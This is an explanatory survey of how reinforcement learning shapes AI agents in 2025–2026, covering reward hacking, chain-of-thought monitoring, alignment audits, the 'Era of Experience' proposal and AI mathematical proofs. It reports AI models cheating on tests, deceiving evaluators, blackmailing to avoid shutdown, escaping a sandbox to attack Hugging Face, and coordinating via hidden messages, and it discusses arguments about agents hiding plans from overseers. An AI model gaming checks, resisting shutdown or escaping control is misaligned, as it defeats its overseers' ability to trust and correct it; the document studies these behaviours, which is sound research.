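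The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that relied on documents, the average rate across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 15% to 65% of the time. The smaller Olmo model also began to misbehave slightly more during otherwise identical training with the loopholes closed. The documents alone increased misbehaviour in two of the four models, which Anthropic hadn't found. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but its misbehaviour fell.

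Learning to cheat can make a model worse in other ways, but doesn't always. These models were small by the leading companies' standards and were trained differently, so the mixed results don't refute Anthropic's, but they make it hard to predict how often the effect would appear in a new model.

### The odd words in o3's reasoning

o3's chain of thought was sometimes very strange. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied it with OpenAI in September 2025 as part of a project on covert behaviour. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that words such as "marinade", "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text. Some had a fairly steady meaning. "Watchers" usually meant the people overseeing the model, and "fudge" tended to accompany rule-breaking. Others changed meaning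 from one passage to the next, in phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

The study suggested that the words work as a private shorthand. In answers to difficult science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as on the web. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Apollo's Bronson Schoen says that the vocabulary grew sharply during RL aimed at improving o3's abilities, and grew faster on science questions than on tests of alignment. This counts against the idea that o3 developed the words mainly to hide its intentions, since it had little to hide when answering a chemistry question. Schoen also says that the words never settled into a stable dictionary, though an efficient new language would be expected to do so.

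The cause of the strange text is still in dispute. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online post about chains of thought, one participant pointed to phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and argued that repeating a word can't be efficient. On this view, o3's language simply drifted because the reward depended on the answer and nothing kept the wording close to normal English. Similar drift would explain why R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English.

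A commenter who had worked on the study agreed about the drift but attributed the repetitive loops almost entirely to later safety training. Before that stage, o3's reasoning was more like hurried notes. OpenAI published a sample from a late stage of RL in which a model's reasoning discusses the risk of getting caught writing code. It includes the line "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which is ungrammatical, but a reader can still follow the concern.

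Another participant replied that no other company's models write anything as odd as o3 did, even though some of them are more capable and have probably had more RL. If so, the vocabulary may come more from how OpenAI trained o3 than from RL in general. The study's contributor answered that the other companies may have trained their models to reason readably, in which case their clean text is weak evidence about what RL produces without such training. Outsiders can't check this because most companies don't disclose enough about their training.

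Strange wording is weak evidence of alien concepts, because where researchers could work out what a word meant, it usually stood for something familiar, such as a supervisor or a broken rule. Whether people can use the text to catch misbehaviour matters more in practice. METR (2025) found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. But training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative.

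Readable text can also be misleading. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a work assessment, and its first seven designs failed. It found where a colleague's designs were saved, wrote that it shouldn't look at them because that would misrepresent its abilities, and opened the file in its next step.

### Leike's reassessment

Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, returned to his 2022 optimism in early 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that it wasn't obvious beforehand whether models would stay aligned after a large increase in RL, since some of the main worries were about models becoming agents that pursue their own aims and hide them. The first models trained with a lot of RL seemed to confirm these worries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on test cases, o1 was frequently deceptive in evaluations, and o3 made many false statements.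 In tests, most of the early models were willing to blackmail people to keep themselves running. Leike was nervous enough in 2025 to write an internal memo about it, which he says has not held up well.

His evidence for the improvement comes from automated audits. One AI agent puts a model in a tempting situation, such as a shutdown it could prevent by harming someone, and another AI judges how the model behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the Claude models from that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level as Opus 4.5. The companies were increasing their use of RL throughout this period.

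The fixes were fairly simple. To stop harmful behaviour by agents, Anthropic added some examples to imitate, RL prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike reports that such misbehaviour was close to zero in the audits from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

A model might behave well in an audit because it recognizes the test. Anthropic found that some training data was making Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and removed that data. The model then suspected tests less and also behaved better, so Leike thinks such suspicion explains only a small part of the progress, at least at Anthropic.

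OpenAI's results are less conclusive. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test, but in conversations resembling real use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The training also made models more aware of being tested, and when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning text, covert actions increased.

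Leike doesn't claim the problem is solved. He repeats his "easy mode" caveat from 2022, since models still aren't really superhuman and people can read and understand what they produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, expects many methods to fail once models are far more capable than people, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

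### Rates and incidents in 2026

Newer models gave a more mixed picture than Leike's audits. Phan and colleagues measured cheating in ten kinds of task, nine of which gave agents a chance to do something dishonest, such as read an answer key. The tenth measured how far a model shifted its estimates to please the user. They also tested four of the agents with "Don't cheat!" added to the prompt:

| Agent | Overall | Board games | Office work | Overall with "Don't cheat!" |
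|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 25% | 55% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 93% | 40% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 55% | – |

These figures don't measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary use, because several of the tasks can't be passed honestly. In one, the agent has to count the jigsaw pieces in a photograph, but the checker marks the correct count as wrong. So the agents were often stuck, which is when they have the most reason to cheat.

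Cheating also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In a separate chess test, the original prompt asked for play good enough to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do unaided. GPT-6 Astra used a hidden engine in 90% of games. When Phan and colleagues instead asked it to show its ability against "other players", the rate fell to 15%.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 other scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all cheated less here than in CheatBench, so Gray Swan's scenarios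 may be less tempting. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

By then cheating had also caused harm outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to a test. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports further details that OpenAI staff gave at a conference in August. The trouble began in May, when a model in training couldn't reach some files it needed and started looking for a way around the restrictions. Models found a way to leave each other messages and later shared a route to the internet. OpenAI noticed only when the models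 crashed a server in early July. It fixed the flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had broken in again.

Rogero argues that OpenAI was training its models while their hacking succeeded, which would have reinforced the hacking. That is plausible, but it's hard to tell how much this contributed. METR (2026), which investigated the incident, had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

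The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models, and the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In many of these cases, the developers had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

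### One goal or many habits?

If RL had given these models the single goal of earning reward, their behaviour should depend on what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of o3 saved during RL, before any safety training. They trained one copy on made-up documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

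A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. More RL had widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78, making o3 much more sensitive to what it had learned the grader rewarded. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect.

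This is the best evidence for the single-goal intuition from any language model so far. But Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situations. A model might think about graders in a coding task that resembles its training but not in an ordinary chat.

The CheatBench results also look more like a collection of habits than a single-minded pursuit of reward. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every office task but hardly ever in board games. The cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42% to 97% when the researchers ran it in different agent software. A single-minded reward-seeker's cheating could also vary if some loopholes were easier to find or if it had different beliefs about each grader. But such an agent should be more careful when it suspects a test of its honesty, and agents that voiced this suspicion cheated more often, in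 75% of runs compared with 62% for the others. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the agents that looked hardest for loopholes may also have been the most likely to suspect a trap.

Some habits that models learn from rewards have nothing to do with winning. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Later models then trained on those answers. The reward made these mentions more likely, even though mentioning goblins was not plausibly one of ChatGPT's goals.

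The attack on Hugging Face fits the single-goal intuition better, because the models disregarded nearly everything except getting the answers. But they were pursuing an assigned task, and a language model gets a new task each time, whereas AlphaGo always had the same one. A language model seems to carry something more like a set of tendencies from task to task. Some of these tendencies are dangerous, but developers can change them. On the nine CheatBench categories that measure dishonest acts, Claude Opus 5 averaged 49% and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 11%.

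The newer model may still score lower either because it is less inclined to cheat or because it has learned that graders now penalize cheating. Models of both kinds would behave alike wherever a grader checks their work, and Højmark and colleagues expect them to differ most where oversight is missing or mistaken.

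## The "Era of Experience" proposal and the dispute over ruthless agents (2025–2026)

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thought by 2025 that AI research had strayed too far from their method. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that language models have nearly used up the good human data, and that copying people can't produce new theorems or technologies. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The data from those actions improves as the agent does, as it did in AlphaZero's self-play.

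Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, as one example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They concede that AlphaZero's approach never moved from simulators to real-world problems, which are open-ended and have no exact score. Language models can handle a wider range of tasks, but in their view the field gave up an agent's ability to discover things for itself. They hope to combine the two strengths.

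Their agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health agent might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and accept a worse week if it led to a better year. It would also learn a world model to predict the effects of its actions, so it could predict how recommending a gym would change the user's heart rate and sleep. AlphaZero looked ahead in a similar way, but it used game rules supplied by its programmers rather than a model it had learned.

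Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They say an AI trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian terms. People got past those ideas by experimenting, and an agent would have to do the same. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to develop concepts alien to humans, though they admit that such agents may be harder to interpret.

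### Rewards from measurements

RLHF rewards answers that look good to a human rater, who may approve of a cake recipe without baking the cake. Silver and Sutton would rather reward the agent when someone eats the cake and reports that it tasted good. They call this a grounded reward because it measures a consequence. Other grounded rewards could come from exam results, profits, carbon dioxide levels or a heart-rate monitor.

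No single measurement captures what a user wants, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take in measurements and the user's requests and return one number. The agent would learn to raise that number, and the user's feedback would gradually change how the network calculates it.

Suppose a fitness agent's daily reward starts out as

r = (steps / 1,000) + hours of sleep

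A day with 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 17, and a day with 9,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep scores 16, so the agent encourages the first kind of day. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system doubles the weight on sleep. The scores are now 22 and 23, so the agent starts to encourage the second, gentler kind of day.

Silver and Sutton think a reward that adapts to people's reactions could make agents safer. If an agent made too many paperclips, people would show concern and the reward would change long before the Earth ran out of material. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect agents to progress more slowly in the real world than AlphaGo Zero did in its quick simulated games, since a drug trial takes time even if a very capable AI designed the drug.

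### What Silver and Sutton did next

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through RL. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It had no product, revenue or public roadmap at the time (The Next Web, *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II.

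The company's plan seems to go further than the 2025 paper. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." AlphaProof, by contrast, started from human proofs. DeepSeek's RL needed pretraining to get started, which suggests that Ineffable's plan will be hard to carry out. Its agent will need a world where early success is easy and the difficulty rises with the agent's ability. Huang and Lin mention "a world built to teach it" but don't describe one.

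Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned. If the world that Ineffable builds is a simulator, their argument is a reason to doubt that it will be enough.

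### Byrnes's objection to the adjustable reward

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on AI that would learn somewhat like the brain does, replied to the paper within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that the most powerful future systems will be RL agents, but he thinks that nobody knows how to make such an agent care about people and that Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward doesn't help.

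In his examples, agents pursue their rewards literally. An agent rewarded for steps on a user's fitness tracker could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the user to report satisfaction.

The fitness formula shows why changing the weights may not help. A paint shaker making two shakes a second would record 172,800 steps a day, worth about 173 points. Doubling the weight on sleep would not change that. Setting the weight on steps to zero would stop this, but the agent could then raise its score by drugging the user to sleep. Byrnes compares the choice among 100 such measurements to a 100-dimensional snake pit, where choosing cleverly doesn't help because every option is bad.

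Silver's answer to this kind of problem, from a podcast that Byrnes quotes, was that a system meant to support human well-being would notice people's distress and change course. Developers already correct agents in roughly this way. When an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race, they could switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and then fail badly, because a sufficiently good planner would treat the correction as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects people to shut it down could hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it.

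The examples require an agent powerful enough to overrule or fool its user. A weaker agent with the same reward might only be an annoying fitness coach, and its developers could learn from its mistakes. Silver and Sutton are counting on developers to learn fast enough to keep up with the agents' growing ability. Byrnes thinks developers will mostly learn to remove the faults they can see.

He considered limiting an agent to short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. That would remove much of the agent's reason to seize power, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks a better reward probably exists, since people are capable and often kind. He suspects that part of the brain's reward system makes kindness and fitting in feel good for their own sake, but nobody knows how that part works.

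### The argument for ruthlessness

In February 2026 Byrnes made a more general argument. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, claims that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and disregard human life whenever that serves its goals, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can build companies for years or invent new sciences isn't acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
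2. Only two explanations hold up in practice. The AI may imitate what skilled people would do, or it may search for actions that lead to outcomes it favours, which is consequentialism.
3. Imitation can't carry an AI arbitrarily far beyond its human data, so superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism.
4. Consequentialist methods look for whatever scores best, by any means available. They are therefore ruthless unless their designers know how to make them otherwise, and at present nobody does.

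Such a search also distorts mild-sounding goals. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because the agent isn't penalized for an undetected lie. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's picture of AlphaGo as a time machine that outputs winning moves, only the outcome affected the choice of move.

Byrnes accepts that today's language models mostly aren't ruthless. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, and most people aren't ruthless. In 2025 he wrote that a chatbot's apparent kindness is some evidence that it really is well disposed. This concession makes his argument more plausible, because polite chatbots don't contradict it, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because he is predicting the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet.

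His one checkable prediction, made in April 2025, was that AI companies would fix o3's dishonesty very soon without any new ideas. The audits Leike described in early 2026 mostly support this, though cheating was still common in some companies' models at the end of that year.

### How far imitation goes

To illustrate the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science with no outside source of knowledge. He thinks language models could not do the same, because they would need a way to tell which new ideas are worth keeping. Without a test against reality, each round of training would build on the last round's mistakes. Such a test would solve the problem, but he thinks it amounts to an objective, and that enough training on an objective produces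 a consequentialist.

Byrnes also distinguishes imitating what someone knows from imitating how they learn. A language model can write like a particular person, and like that person after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics. He doubts that it could imitate the learning itself well enough to develop a subject that nobody has invented. He compares this to training a network to imitate AlphaZero's improvement through self-play. The network might copy the play of each version it had seen but fail to produce the next one.

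One commenter objected that people invent things, so a good imitation of people would too. If language models can't, they are poor imitators, and imitation itself may not be the problem. The objection is fair, and a system that makes discoveries in a humanlike way may be possible. But building one would require training data from which a model could learn that skill, and people rarely write down the years of confusion that precede a new field.

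Byrnes's claim that ability comes almost entirely from pretraining looks weaker than it did in February. He cited several papers for it, including the one by Yue and colleagues on what RL adds. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No human text contained that proof. If imitation explains Claude's part in it, imitation can achieve more than Byrnes's argument suggests. If RL explains it, RL has added a great deal of ability to a model that is still far from ruthless in most conversations.

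He could correctly reply that proving a theorem in existing mathematics, with a computer checking each step, is much easier than centuries of unaided invention in a sealed box. But that makes his argument matter less, because systems well short of his standard can evidently do research of the highest quality.

Byrnes also said he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a system using only RL with verifiable rewards, and the system wasn't ruthless. Ineffable may come close to testing this if it succeeds without pretraining. He would probably be confused if a model's reasoning became unrecognizable in any language and the model still behaved well. o3's odd vocabulary falls far short of this, because readers can usually understand it.

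Finally, he might be confused by successes that a base model had only about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with the cleverest sampling. A long proof can seem to meet this condition without meeting it. Suppose a proof has 333 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one go is 0.5³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if a checker can test each step separately, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or about 666 in total. To show that RL was essential, researchers would have to show that the base model fails even with the same checker and tools. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for the proofs of 2026.

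### Whether a good character would last

Some of Byrnes's readers accepted that future models would be consequentialists but doubted that they would be ruthless. They argued that a model that starts from human text might keep humanlike goals while RL makes it better at achieving them, and that good scientists and entrepreneurs pursue outcomes for decades without becoming sociopaths. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that character training, which teaches a model to act on a described set of values, would still work as the model kept learning.

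Byrnes expects long-term learning to dilute whatever a model learned from people. If each year of new learning involved as much training as the original pretraining, pretraining would make up only 1% of the total after 99 years. The commenter suggested that developers keep mixing in character training. If it made up a tenth of each year's training, its share would stay at about 10%.

Byrnes replied that a constant share might not have a constant effect. Character training works partly because, in human writing, people who describe themselves as honest tend to behave honestly afterward. If everyone who promised honesty online then told a lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. This connection could weaken as a model moves away from human text. Developers could instead have a fixed AI judge score the model's character, but a model trained hard to score well with one judge may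 learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses, much as the adversary exploited KataGo's.

Another commenter doubted that ruthlessness would benefit an AI, arguing that someone who only pretended to love their friends would eventually slip up, and that developers can examine an AI far more closely than friends examine each other. Byrnes thinks pretending is easy. He points out that people can discuss a television character's problems and then the actor's without confusing the two, and he believes most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons. He also warns that training against signs of scheming can teach an AI to hide them.

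An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 partly supports both sides. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. Yet it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026).

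So a good character can survive a lot of bad RL, at least in a model that starts with one. But Hacker Opus's refusals broke down when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. Byrnes's argument is about agents that would treat nearly everything as a task with a score, and Hacker Opus behaved worst when the researchers made a situation look like such a task.

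### Does reward become the agent's goal?

People often assume that an agent trained on reward wants reward. In a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target", the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this misunderstands what reward does. In a simple form of RL, the update after an action is

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely. A measures how much better the reward was than expected, and α sets the size of the step. Reward affects the update only through A, which scales the change after the agent has acted. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it.

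*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning. The robot might learn a rule such as "if there is trash near the middle of my view, grab it". Reward strengthens the rule, but the rule is about trash, not reward. A robot made up of such rules would have no particular reason to take over the machine that hands out its rewards.

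Turner's argument shows that an agent needn't come to want reward, but it doesn't rule this out. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in many tasks, so RL may strengthen that habit. This seems to have happened in o3, which became far more responsive during RL to what it had learned about its grader. In December 2026 the pseudonymous researcher vigji repeated the o3 test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The two results suggest that whether RL strengthens the habit depends on the training. Researchers have started to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, using a framework introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

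AlphaZero is the usual exception to Turner's thesis because it plans towards winning, which is what its reward measures. The exception applies to AlphaZero's hand-written search but not to its network, which DeepMind trained only to predict, without the update above. The search gets the true result from the rules when a line of play reaches the end of the game, and otherwise relies on the network's estimate.

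Even the search selects moves by predicted reward, which can differ from the actual reward, as it did when KataGo faced the ring attack. Byrnes expects the same gap in other agents that plan with a learned value estimate. He illustrates it with people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge the plan by what they value now, even though the drug would be intensely rewarding. An AI could reject its developers' intended goal in the same way. Training would correct its value estimate only after it had acted, which would be too late if it had already copied itself to another company's computers.

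AlphaZero also couldn't consider changing its reward. But the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would plan with a model of the real world, which might include the sensors, the user and the developers, so Turner's thesis offers little reassurance about them. One of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that such a planner maximizes an internal score, which could in principle track obedience or keeping promises. The commenter added that a long search might find plans that score highly for obedience without being obedient.

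Current language models have no hand-written search, so the AlphaZero exception doesn't apply to them directly. But the Sokoban agent learned to plan inside its network from reward alone, so a language model could do the same. Researchers would then have to find out what goal it was planning towards.

### Would anyone buy an agent that is hard to steer?

A more practical objection is that customers won't pay for AI that ignores what they want. People discussed this in the December 2025 exchange about hard-to-steer AI, and a commenter raised it again under Byrnes's February essay. The commenter argued that because unsafe agents wouldn't sell, any AI that reached human level would have to be at least tolerably aligned, and that developers would have had years of practice by then.

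Byrnes gives several answers in his two essays. Some jobs, such as playing chess or designing chips, don't need an agent with good intentions, and he is happy for ruthless optimizers to do them. In broader jobs, developers can train away whatever customers complain about, so he expects RL agents to become more impressive and more profitable for quite a while without anyone solving the underlying problem. A sufficiently capable agent would also cooperate, and give its customers nothing to complain about, for as long as cooperation served its goals.

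Byrnes also notes that Jeff Bezos earned about $250 billion, so 100 AI systems with the same talent could in principle earn $25 trillion over 20 years. With that much profit possible, a company that paused to study its agents could lose to one that didn't.

The commenter is right that customers push companies to fix visible faults, and this has probably helped make chatbots better behaved. But the pressure has limits. Google and xAI released models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs, and Ineffable raised its $1.1 billion before it had anything customers could try.

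## AI proofs of famous conjectures: can people understand what the systems found? (2024–2026)

Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience, AlphaProof, came from mathematics. By the end of 2026, mathematics had also become the fullest test of whether superhuman reasoning is foreign to people. AlphaGo gave experts only a move and a few numbers, so they had to work out the reasons themselves. A proof must contain its reasons, so experts can study the whole argument and identify what is new.

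### AlphaProof: AlphaZero's method with a proof checker

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one tactic might write the numbers as 2j and 2k, and the next might rewrite their sum as 2(j + k). After each tactic, Lean shows what is left to prove. AlphaProof treats what is left as AlphaZero treats a board position, with tactics as the moves and a complete proof as a win.

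Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. The network first learned from human-written text, code and Lean proofs. RL needed far more problems than existed in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm, because a mistranslated problem was still one that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. A tree search guided by the network looked for proofs, and the network learned from the ones Lean accepted.

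In self-play, AlphaZero's opponent was always about as strong as AlphaZero itself, but a hard mathematics problem doesn't become easier for a weak solver. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as special cases, and trained on them until it could solve the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of about 600 contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days of computation, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

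A year later, an OpenAI language model not built specially for mathematics solved five of the six problems under the same conditions as the contestants. Alexander Wei of OpenAI presented this as a milestone for general-purpose RL, according to Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025). The famous results of 2026 also came from language models.

### From contest problems to open ones

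In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows barely faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to build sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. Even an ε this small disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed ε above zero. People evidently understood the proof well enough to improve on it. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Within a week other researchers had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove a second major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

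On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. According to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, it had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. The average solution took about three hours' worth of computation. The results included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, by a ranking that Zvi cites.

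### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October 6 manuscripts proves a conjecture by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3 and x₂ − x₃ = 5, in which numbers wrap around at some prime p, as hours do on a clock. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because choosing any value for x₁ determines x₂, then x₃ and so on. If the best choice satisfies only 99% of the equations, this method can fail, because nobody knows which 1% to ignore, and using one of those makes every later value wrong. Khot conjectured that for large enough p, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It follows that for many optimization problems, people already know the best approximation that any fast method can guarantee, unless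 P equals NP.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported in his post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that she said OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. The construction is a code, a way of writing a message with so much repetition that a few spot checks can expose an error. One older example, the Hadamard code, records whether the sum of each possible selection of the message's bits is odd or even, so a three-bit message becomes eight entries. Earlier attempts had used this code and another called the Long Code, and had got stuck.

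In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Moshkovitz sums up the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". So she could describe the new construction to colleagues in terms they already knew.

OpenAI's write-up was hard to read, and Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time on it for several weeks, with help from Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. She gave two talks on the proof in late October and a three-hour public lecture on November 4. The lecture didn't reach the soundness analysis, which shows that the test catches bad encodings. In mid-November, experts were still writing more readable versions of the proof.

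### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Ten days after that release, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition names up to three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but under the hypothesis, the worst-case time would always grow at least as fast as e^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard.

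OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like

e^(n/√log n)

which is slower than e^(cn) for every fixed c once n is large enough. It can take a while. Ignoring constants, the exponent is about 0.38n for a thousand variables and 0.27n for a million, and it drops below 0.1n only beyond 10⁴³ variables. Anthropic's paper says its own result has no bearing on solving such puzzles in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). That page also reports that Anthropic's model found its core algorithm without human input.

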